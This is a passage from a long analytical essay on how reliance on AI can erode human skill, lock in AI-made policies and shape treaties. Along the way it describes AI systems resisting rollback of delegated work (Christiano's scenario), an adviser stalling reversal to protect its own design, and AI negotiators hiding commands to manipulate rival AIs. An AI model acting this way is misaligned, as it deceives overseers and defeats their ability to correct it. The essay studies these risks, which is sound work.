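The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since whether they felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong. A long, detailed defence of a policy could therefore make reviewers more confident without improving their judgment.

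The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers about subjects that few of them had to decide on. Officials usually have weeks to look up claims, and colleagues and opponents who can look them up too. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, and an AI adviser asked for a balanced assessment might behave quite differently. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

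The fading of persuasion over time helps most when people can reconsider their decisions. A law stays in force even if the minister who signed it later becomes less convinced. Knowledge of the subject seems to offer a little protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Officials who lost expertise by relying on AI might therefore also become somewhat easier for it to persuade.

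## How reliance weakens human skill and deepens itself

People can check AI-made designs only if they keep the skill to do it, and relying on AI may erode that skill. This could create a loop in which people delegate work to AI, practise it less, become worse at judging the results, and so have more reason to delegate. If every step is strong enough, a society that relies on AI could become dependent on it without anyone choosing that. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

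The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the start of this loop in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the routine parts of a job and leave the exceptions to a human operator. Operators then get less practice for the moments when they must step in, as Collins notes in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026). Their skills weaken even though taking over in an emergency requires more skill than ordinary operation.

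Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant can hide the problem, because they learned by running the plant by hand and keep some of that skill. Their successors never had it. She also thought that the most successful automation might require the most spending on training, because its operators intervene so rarely. Rulemaking could lose skill in the same way. An agency might leave routine rules to AI and ask its lawyers to handle only the difficult ones, such as a rule for a new kind of pipeline. Today's lawyers wrote many routine rules before they took on difficult ones, but their successors would not have that practice.

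### Evidence from doctors and programmers

Deskilling is the decline of a human ability that a machine has taken over. The best-known evidence of it comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the AI was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it.

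The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

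The study was observational, and the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, calls an important gap because that time could significantly affect how much they found. Detection also fell most at the centres that had started highest, which could happen if a few unusually good months were followed by ordinary ones. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

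Lack of practice probably doesn't explain the drop, even if AI caused it. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so their skill seems unlikely to have faded in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI support become less focused and less motivated when they work without it. That would still harm patients, but attention should be easier to restore than a lost skill.

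A longer study found no decline in doctors' detection rates when they worked without AI. According to a 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years and compared over 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, while those who started with low rates did not change. The team included developers of the AI system and did not study beginners. In both studies, doctors still worked without AI part of the time, so neither shows what happens when doctors always use it.

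Beginners face a different risk, because they may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers as part of an Anthropic fellowship programme. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of Python tools that none had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

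The quiz tested whether participants could find errors, read code and understand the concepts behind it. It left out writing code, so it mostly measured the skills a person needs to supervise an AI programmer. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference, and the gap was widest in finding errors. The AI group was not significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

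Scores varied a great deal with how people used the assistant:

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code writing | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find errors and confirm answers | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
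| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions. The trial lasted about an hour and tested people immediately, so it shows that beginners can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but not that they stay behind for years. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents that do the work without needing questions from the user.

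They also cite earlier studies in which people's work improved with AI and the improvement disappeared when people worked alone again. Those results suggest that people learned little from the AI's help, but do not show that it made anyone worse at the work.

### Accepting the machine's answer

People who have lost no skill can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Collins lists several older studies of this, including a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people with no aid. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris found that operators who had been monitoring an automated process were slower to notice its errors and step in than people who did the task by hand.

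Trained professionals seem to do this too. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments, which they describe as early-stage work that may need confirmation in real clinics. In one, doctors were significantly worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. In the other, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. A 2025 survey of office workers by Lee and colleagues found that people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, though a survey can't show which came first.

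But accepting more AI advice can be reasonable. Collins points out that since Paul Meehl's work in 1954, a large body of research has shown that statistical prediction outperforms human judgement in some fields. In those fields, a reviewer who often overrules the machine may make the results worse.

This makes one proposed warning sign hard to interpret. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview published by the American policy research organisation RAND, its researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations. A falling rate could mean that reviewers have stopped thinking critically about the recommendations, or that the AI has improved. To tell which, someone has to know how many of the accepted recommendations were wrong.

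### From weaker judgement to more delegation

There is much less evidence that people delegate more because their judgement has weakened. Four of Shen and Tamkin's participants began by asking AI a question or two and ended up having it write all their code, but this happened within minutes. Shen and Tamkin also cite research in which computing students with weaker coding skills were more likely to ask AI for help, but those students may have been weak before they used it. Others were reluctant to use AI coding tools because they worried about becoming dependent on them, which could lead them to delegate less.

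According to Collins's summary, *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 Anthropic study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues, found patterns of AI use that undermined people's autonomy, and the potential for such disempowerment appeared to be growing. The loop would predict this trend, but it might also reflect a change in who uses Claude or what they ask about. Conversations also don't show whether a user could still have made the decision alone.

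In a trial with small-business owners in Kenya, which Shen and Tamkin also cite, AI advice improved results for owners whose businesses were already doing well and worsened them for the rest. This may be because the better managers could tell which advice to follow. If so, people with weaker judgement, who have the most reason to rely on AI, may gain the least from it.

Weaker checking can also make AI look better than it is. Suppose an agency's reviewers catch 60% of flawed designs, but without practice that rate falls by a tenth of its value each year. After five years they would catch 0.6 × 0.9^5, or about 35%. If 10 in every 100 designs are flawed throughout, the reviewers would catch 6 and miss 4 at first, but catch about 3.5 and miss about 6.5 five years later. The agency would record 41% fewer flaws even though the AI had not improved, and a manager who trusted those records might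 reasonably cut the review team.

If the AI did improve, the loss of skill might not matter. With only 5 flawed designs in 100 by the fifth year, about 3.2 would get through, which is fewer than the original 4. The public would be better off with worse reviewers. This holds only while the AI's flaws become rarer as it gets more capable. A system with hidden aims could become more capable and more dangerous at the same time, and by then the reviewers would catch far less. (The steady 10% decline is a simplification, since a skill may level off well above zero.)

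Something similar may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy centres. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, so it seemed to help. But before AI was introduced, they had found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined from using AI. Zhou finds this hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI. She cites a review of 44 trials in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without.

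### When shared knowledge runs down

This kind of loop could destroy human skill entirely or leave it at a lower but stable level. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) work out the conditions for each outcome in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

Their model has two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms, and is useless without general knowledge. People who study their own case also add slightly to the stock of general knowledge, but each contribution is so small that nobody considers it when deciding how much to study. When AI gives advice about the specific case, people study less, so the stock of general knowledge grows more slowly or shrinks.

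Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate the facts that matter to everyone. The stock in the next period, X′, follows from

1/X′ = 1/(X + c) + s

where c is what people add through their effort and s is how much the world changes in the meantime, making old knowledge out of date. As an invented example, let s be 0.1 and c be 5. A stock of 5 then stays at 5, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI halves what people add, the stock sinks towards 3.9.

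In the model it would sink further, because people choose their effort, e, so that a little more would cost as much as it brought in:

e^(α − 1) = D × k × G(X) × g(p + ke + τ)

The left side is the burden of extra effort, which rises with e at a rate set by α. On the right, D is the value of getting both the general and the specific part right, k is how much a person learns about their case from each unit of effort, and G(X) is the chance of getting the general part right. The last bracket adds up prior knowledge (p), effort (ke) and AI advice (τ) to give how precisely a person knows their own case. The function g is the benefit of knowing it slightly better, which shrinks as precision grows. More accurate AI therefore makes effort less rewarding. A smaller stock of general knowledge also makes effort less rewarding, which adds to the decline.

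The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the return on it falls, represented in the model by ε = 1/(α − 1). If ε is 4, halving the return cuts effort to a sixteenth. Keeping a very small stock X from shrinking takes effort proportional to X^2, while people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2). A small stock therefore recovers if ε is below 4 but disappears if ε is above 4, because effort then falls faster than the amount needed as the stock shrinks.

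When ε is above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it, but more accurate AI raises the starting amount required. Beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge vanishes however much the society started with. When ε is below 4, knowledge settles at a positive level, though more accurate AI still lowers that level. In both cases, under a mild technical condition, sufficiently accurate AI leaves people worse off in the long run, even though moderately accurate AI may help them.

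The room for error could be small. As the number of people who pool their knowledge grows without limit, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the accuracy that causes total collapse. If ε is above 4, α is below 1.25, so this limit is more than 80% of the accuracy that causes collapse. The MIT Stone Center describes a policy based on the model, with a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. To set such a cap, a government would need to know roughly where the threshold was.

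A sixteenfold cut in effort is an extremely strong response to a halved reward, and the theory doesn't show that any real profession responds that way. Acemoglu and colleagues note that compulsory standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less sensitive to rewards. Their basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When they let AI generate useful data, some general knowledge remains after the collapse.

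Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that including older people would change its results about stability. Experts do teach their successors, but usually while working with them, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide in which automating entry-level tasks interrupts this teaching. If so, overlapping generations would delay the loss, much as Bainbridge's first operators did, but might not prevent it.

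The main evidence for the model's mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing there but stresses that catastrophe is not guaranteed. Acemoglu and colleagues think the evidence strongly indicates that people are asking AI instead. The decline supports the claim that people share less, but it doesn't prove that programmers know less.

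The AI in this model has no hidden aims, and its advice is never biased. Each person gains from following it, at least at first. The model therefore supports accounts in which people lose control without the AI being hostile.

### Counting who can decide

In the RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) model the power to decide rather than knowledge. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

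In a hypothetical panel of five officials who decide by majority, any three can settle a question. There are ten such groups of three, and at first all are entirely human. If h members are human, the number of all-human groups is h(h − 1)(h − 2)/6. Replacing one official with an AI system therefore cuts the number from ten to four, replacing a second cuts it to one, and replacing a third cuts it to zero. Although each replacement changes only one seat, the third leaves the humans unable to decide anything on their own and lets the AI systems outvote them.

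In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. AI can also gain influence without a seat on the panel, by shaping which options the panel sees. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control, and it would leave the number of human votes unchanged.

The count would also miss a loss of skill, because officials keep their votes even when they can no longer judge a design. Moon and Boudreaux recommend separately assessing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, which would require people who still had the expertise. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux gives lost skills as one reason the end state might be irreversible.

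### Judging a design without being able to make it

Losing a skill can do harm even if a machine keeps it, because some of the machine's work, such as a pension law made by AI, is work nobody can quickly check. Many people who own calculators would struggle with long division on paper, but this rarely matters because anyone can quickly check a calculator's answer.

A better version of the objection is that people need to be able to judge designs but not make them, as with the Princeton chips. Judging a policy means knowing what it is for, working out which conditions could make it fail and noticing which options are missing. A good reviewer might do this without being able to draft the policy.

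Making designs and judging them are hard to separate completely as skills, because people often learn where designs fail by making ones that fail. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers who worked without AI made more errors and were better at finding errors afterwards. Yet the two participants with the highest average score had let AI write the code and then asked questions until they understood it. If that held more widely, people could stay good at judging designs without much practice at making them, provided they kept working to understand them. The colonoscopy results indicate that judging is also at risk, since a doctor looking for adenomas is judging rather than making something.

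In a convincing test, people who had relied on AI for years would look for planted flaws in realistic designs without its help. To pass, they would have to do about as well as people who still made such designs themselves. The test would need some unfamiliar kinds of flaw, and enough sound designs that nobody could do well by rejecting everything. It would also have to include people who trained after AI arrived, because older reviewers may be using skills they learned without it. Okumura and colleagues' three-year study comes closest, but it covers only experienced doctors at one centre.

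If long-term AI users passed such a test, the loop between reliance and skill loss would be much weaker than critics fear, because people could delegate design work and still notice bad designs. But they would need someone who could write a replacement.

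## Why a working design becomes hard to undo

After a reviewer finds a serious flaw in an AI-made design, somebody still has to withdraw or replace it. This usually gets harder the longer the design has been in use, and a design that does well early on attracts more use. The process can end in lock-in, where an arrangement persists, whatever its merits, because it has become too hard to abandon.

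### How the cost of leaving grows

Suppose a government adopts an AI-designed formula for deciding who gets housing benefit. In the first month it could return to the old rules by switching the old software back on. Five years later it has retrained its staff, rebuilt its computer systems and signed long contracts, all of which would be worth little without the formula. The officials who could work out a claim under the old rules have retired, so the government has lost its fallback, a maintained alternative that could take over. Landlords have set their rents by what the formula pays, and several firms depend on the income from running it. The offices that handle school meals and student grants use its results to decide their own cases, so withdrawing it would disrupt them too.

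A good formula would attract the same contracts and dependants as a bad one, so the difficulty of abandoning it isn't evidence for or against doing so. Some obstacles are also harder to overcome than others. A government can write off software in an afternoon, but training an official takes years, and the landlords will campaign against any change.

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. *Social Control of Technological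 Risks* adds that politics also makes change harder, because by the time people know enough to say which controls they want, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed around it.

Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency that people sometimes escape. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons decades after manufacturers began using them, which was easier because industry could supply substitutes. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* says Collingridge himself wanted to solve the dilemma, mostly by urging people to take more control over how a technology enters social life. AI might help by forecasting side effects earlier, although a forecast from the system that made the design would add little independent evidence.

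### How the worse option can win

People can get stuck with a worse option even if each of them chooses sensibly. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) sets out a model of how this happens, and the economist W. Brian Arthur published the finished version in 1989. Adopters in the model know exactly what each technology offers when they choose. They can still get stuck because technologies improve as more people use them, as supersonic aircraft did once engineers had experience of flying them.

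In a numerical example from the 1989 article, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B. Both improve with use, but B improves faster and becomes the better choice once it has more than 30 adopters. The adopters could be cities choosing a traffic-control system, where each adoption of A adds 0.1 to its payoff and each adoption of B adds 0.3.

The first city chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and also chooses A. After 100 cities have done the same, A yields 20, while B still yields 4 because nobody has tried it. If all 100 had chosen B, it would now yield 34, so the cities missed the better system even though each made a reasonable choice.

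Correcting this has also become more expensive. A subsidy of just over 6 would have persuaded the first city to try B, but the next city would need more than 16. Arthur concludes that once a technology is locked in, small subsidies have no effect, but a large one can drive out the leading technology altogether.

When adopters have different needs, chance can decide which system wins. Suppose half the cities have a street plan that suits system A and half have one that suits system B. A city gains 10 from using the system that suits it, and 1 more for each earlier city that chose the same system as it does. The cities choose one at a time in an order that nobody can predict. At first each picks the system that suits it, so the lead shifts at random. Once A is 11 cities ahead, however, even cities suited to B do better with A, so every later city picks A. The two systems are equally likely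 to win, and on average it takes 121 cities for one of them to get an 11-city lead.

The result depends on payoffs that rise with use, and many payoffs do not. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers run out of good places for dams, which leaves room for other sources of electricity. A policy's payoffs can rise or fall with use. A benefit formula may improve as courts settle its unclear points, and it becomes more useful to each office when other offices share it. *Path Dependence* explains that railways work in the same way, because a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it.

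Arthur thinks the most common real case is simpler than his model. People choose a technology for good reasons, conditions change, and by then everything around the technology has adapted to it. He gives the narrow gauge of British railways and the programming language FORTRAN as examples. An AI-made design could become a problem in the same way, even if it was the best choice when people adopted it.

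### How often it has happened

Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck with inferior options. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that proven cases of avoidable lock-in are very hard to find. They accept that past choices, such as which factories were built or which languages people learned, constrain present ones, and that some choices turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known. In their view, a market has failed only if people could have recognised and reached something better but did not.

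That requires somebody to know that B is better and still fail to profit from knowing it. If nobody could see how both systems would improve, nobody made an avoidable mistake. If every city could see it, and all of them shared the eventual payoff, they would choose B together. Anyone who owned B could also pay the first cities to adopt it and earn the money back from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 adopters, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on such payments, while A's owner could spend no more than 1,450.

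Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the standard examples. Betamax had an early lead over VHS, and for almost two years Sony had the American video market nearly to itself. VHS moved ahead within months of the summer of 1977, when RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, against two for Betamax. This history contradicts the common belief that VHS beat a superior rival through luck and momentum. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Arthur calls plainly inefficient for touch-typing. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the evidence for that highly problematic, and Lewin's review of their side of the argument is largely appreciative.

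The VHS story is good evidence that a product can lose its lead quickly when buyers can see that a rival is better. It is less reassuring about public policy, because nobody owns an alternative pension law or can charge later users for the cost of introducing it. An opposition party has a similar incentive to promise an alternative, since doing so can win votes, but only if voters can tell that the alternative is better.

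Liebowitz and Margolis also ask whether lock-in is inefficient, but the concern here is whether people are stuck with a design they would not choose today. Suppose people discover after ten years that a design was a mistake, and that replacing it would now cost more than it would save. Liebowitz and Margolis see no inefficiency in this case because nobody could have known, and they may be right that keeping the design is the best remaining choice. The people living under it are still stuck with it. The shortage of proven market failures therefore does not show that this kind of lock-in is rare.

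### When reversal stops paying

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a mistake can become too costly to undo. A design brings benefits worth 10 units a year, but reviewers later find that it also does 15 units of harm a year. Ending it would therefore save 5 units a year, or 50 over the next ten years. Reversing the design would have cost 20 units on the day of adoption, but that cost rises by 40% a year. Three years after adoption it is about 55 units, more than the ten-year saving.

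| Years in use when people find the harm | Cost of reversal | Saving over the next ten years | Result of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 30 better off |
| 1 | 28 | 50 | 22 better off |
| 2 | 39 | 50 | 11 better off |
| 3 | 55 | 50 | 5 worse off |
| 4 | 77 | 50 | 27 worse off |

Reversing the design is worthwhile only for about the first 2.7 years, so people have to find the harm within that time. After that, a government that knew all the facts would keep the design, even though adopting it was a mistake and it does more harm than good every year. If the harm took five years to appear, reversal would no longer be worthwhile by the time anyone had reason to object.

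More serious harm extends the limit less than one might expect. If the net harm were three times as great, ending the design would save 150, but the limit would rise only to about 6 years. Slowing the growth in the cost of reversal is often more effective. With the harm unchanged, the limit would be about 5 years if that cost grew by 20% a year, and about 9.6 years if it grew by 10%. A government can slow that growth by keeping the old system in working order, or by stopping other offices from building on the new one until it has been shown to work.

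The steady 40% increase is the least realistic part of the example. The cost may level off once everyone who will depend on a design already does. It can also fall when equipment wears out and has to be replaced anyway. Adopters in Arthur's model choose only at that point. On the other hand, the example assumes that whoever pays for reversal also counts all the harm. If tenants suffer the harm and the treasury pays for reversal, the treasury may decide against it much earlier.

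### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented test of this reasoning. People designed it, and its method was simple. The government used tax office income data to look for overpaid welfare recipients, and relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a year's earnings evenly over every fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, averaging would credit her with A$1,000 in every fortnight. She would appear to have hidden income during months when she earned nothing.

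LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Department of Human Services set out the scheme's main features in June 2014, and that the Department of Social Services received legal advice that November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The scheme still started in July 2015, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. By the end of 2016 it faced heavy public criticism, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry by Australia's banking regulator. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued even though a tribunal that hears welfare appeals rejected averaging in numerous individual cases.

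A lawsuit brought the change. The Guardian's *Government admits robodebt was unlawful as it settles legal challenge* (2019) reports that in November 2019 the government conceded that a A$2,500 debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful, and the Federal Court declared it so with the consent of both sides. A class action began the same month. The government said it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it cancelled the existing ones. That November it agreed to repay A$751 million with A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*.

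By then, the Robodebt scheme had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Evidence from the inquiry led to an appeal, and *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) dealt with replacing the original settlement more than six years after the government's concession. No settlement could repair all of the damage. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

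Detection was therefore quick, but it achieved very little by itself. Five years passed between the legal advice and the concession in court, and nearly three between the public outcry and the concession. Commissioner Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. She also found that the Ombudsman and other oversight bodies had not hindered the scheme at all. In the invented example, reversal has to begin while it is still worthwhile, so the relevant delay lasts until somebody with the power to end the design has to act. Finding the harm in the first year and arguing about it for three more would still mean a bill of 77.

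Robodebt had other features that made it easier to undo than an AI-made design might be. Its flaw took one sentence to explain, and a lawyer could compare the method with the statute. The people it harmed knew they had received a bill, and some had payslips to prove it wrong. Officials could stop averaging income without building a replacement. Few outsiders depended on the scheme, and it gave voters no benefit they would have missed. A successful AI-made pension system could differ in all these ways.

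Holmes described public servants who went to great lengths to please ministers looking for savings, and those ministers had defended the scheme as their own. An AI-made design might be easier to abandon in this respect, because officials may find it less embarrassing to admit that a computer got something wrong. But whoever approved the design would still have a reputation to protect.

Australia may be making a similar mistake with care for older people. Assessors decide how much help someone gets at home using an automated tool that often underestimates what people need. They are not allowed to correct its results, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), which reports a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group. The assessors still have their jobs and could act as a fallback, but the rules forbid them to use their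 judgement.

### Whether the systems doing the work would allow it

In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to take back work they had delegated to AI. One is that they may have no comparable alternative. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people may worry about its overall effect but have no good way to opt out unless many of them act together.

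In this argument, each country or firm is like a late-choosing city in Arthur's model, which does worse by switching alone even if everyone would gain by switching together. The argument applies even if the AI systems are aligned and entirely obedient.

His other reason is that the systems might refuse. He imagines 10 billion humans alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability that do almost all the work, including most of the work of armies. If people then found that things were going badly, the systems might already have taken over the means of giving the work to someone else, and nearly everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose rolling the changes back. He contrasts this with a case in which employees have embezzled a little money. Christiano does not expect a dramatic revolt by default. He compares humanity to someone who is very rich on paper but whose instructions never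 lead to anything, and who cannot find out whom to hold responsible.

Christiano's version of this second argument requires misaligned AI, because an aligned system would help people dismantle its own work if they decided to. But people want different things. An AI system that faithfully serves a landlord would oppose ending the housing formula because the landlord does, and it might be very good at lobbying. A weaker version of the argument therefore requires only that some owners of AI systems would lose out if the design were undone.

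The two versions need different remedies. A government can outvote landlords or compensate them, as governments have often done with groups that stood to lose from reform. It cannot do either with AI systems that pursue their own aims and run the offices that would carry out the decision.

A government also couldn't tell from an AI system's advice whether the system was honest or was trying to protect the design. In the invented example, an honest adviser would recommend reversal after two years but advise against it after three, when the cost exceeds the saving. An adviser trying to protect the design would only have to delay the question for a year. It could then give the same advice as the honest one, using correct figures.

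### Using AI to undo what AI has built

AI could also make reversal easier by rewriting old software quickly, as it did with Bun. Old software is a large part of why organisations struggle to leave old arrangements. For the housing formula, AI could restore the earlier software, recalculate every claim and draft the transitional rules. It could also teach new officials how the old system worked, if somebody had kept the records.

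In the invented example, halving the cost of reversal at every date would extend the time limit from about 2.7 years to 4.8, and cutting the cost by nine-tenths would extend it to about 9.6. But the same tools let other offices build on a new design faster. If AI halved the cost of reversal but also doubled its growth rate, from 40% to 80% a year, the limit would return to about 2.7 years. AI extends the limit only if it speeds up dismantling more than building, and there is little evidence on whether it does so outside software.

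Making a design easier to undo leaves people in control if they can say what they want restored and check that they got it. The Bun project could do both because it had the old program and its tests. A government could do much the same if it had kept its old benefit rules and a sample of claims correctly decided under them. If its officials remembered only that the old system had seemed fairer, they would have to ask AI for a new design and judge it with whatever skill they had left.

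If only the AI that made a design can undo it, people can reverse the design easily only while that AI cooperates. A different AI system, or a team that could do the work more slowly without AI, would protect them if the first one refused. Two AI systems from different companies might still miss the same problems, so the team would be the safer fallback, although it would cost more to keep.

Software can't fix everything that makes a design hard to undo. AI can recalculate a refund in seconds, but it can't undo the years someone spent without the money, and a landlord will object just as strongly even if the code is easy to change. If the design is part of a treaty, the other countries that signed it also have a say in changing it.

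## Treaties and agreements designed by AI

A parliament that regrets a housing formula can repeal it by majority vote. If the formula were part of a treaty, the same vote would only open a negotiation, because no party can change a treaty alone. Governments deliberately make treaties hard to change or leave, and much of a treaty's value comes from this. If either side could quit an arms agreement overnight, each would have to keep preparing for the other to leave.

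Agreements are a special case among AI-made designs because the parties to a treaty want it to be hard to reverse. In a pension law, that difficulty is an unwanted side effect that officials can try to limit. An AI system that found a stronger way to bind the parties to a treaty would have done its job well, but it would also have made it harder for them to escape terms that turned out to be bad.

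### AI as a mediator

There is no public record of an AI system working out most of the substance of a treaty now in force. Diplomats could be using AI to draft treaties without disclosing it, as officials who write US regulations can, but published work mostly concerns the more modest task of helping people find wording they can all accept.

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement through reasoned discussion under fair conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The members of a small group each write a private opinion on a question of British policy, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model then writes many candidate statements of the group's shared view. A second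 model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the candidates. The system uses these predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. After the members criticise it, the system writes revised statements and holds another election.

Under the voting rule in these elections, a statement wins if it would beat every rival in a head-to-head vote. Three members out of five can therefore elect their favourite, however strongly the other two object. The minority had more influence during revision, when successful statements incorporated the dissenters' criticisms while keeping the majority's position.

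The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. In an evenly split population, that equals about four people in 100 changing sides. The findings held in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population. But 56% is a narrow majority, the human mediators were not professionals, and the system didn't check whether what people said was true.

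For treaties, the more serious limit is that the system looks for the statement people will endorse, which is only a proxy for a good agreement. Diplomats already know how to get two parties to sign the same text by leaving the disputed point vague. An AI system scored on signatures would have an incentive to do this wherever the parties disagreed, and they would discover the disagreement only after the treaty bound them. Participants in the experiments did not face this risk because their statements were not binding.

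Later projects have been larger or closer to diplomacy. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of the Bowling Green area of Kentucky voted on one another's ideas for its future. Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort the ideas and summarise where people agreed. The residents wrote the ideas, so AI designed very little. That spring, NPR reported on a tool from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that drew on hundreds of peace treaties to look for terms that might end the war in Ukraine.

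AI systems have also negotiated with each other. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues asked people to write instructions for AI negotiators and then ran well over 100,000 negotiations between them. Warm negotiators did better overall, while dominant ones were especially good at winning a larger share. Some used methods unavailable to human diplomats, such as hiding commands in a message to make the other AI reveal its position. A government that sent an AI system to negotiate would have to worry about both the system's own aims and the other side taking control of it.

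An AI mediator that can persuade people is also less reassuring than one that can only summarise. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters. If two delegations are both satisfied with an AI mediator's text, they may have moved towards each other's positions, or the mediator may simply have persuaded them to sign.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

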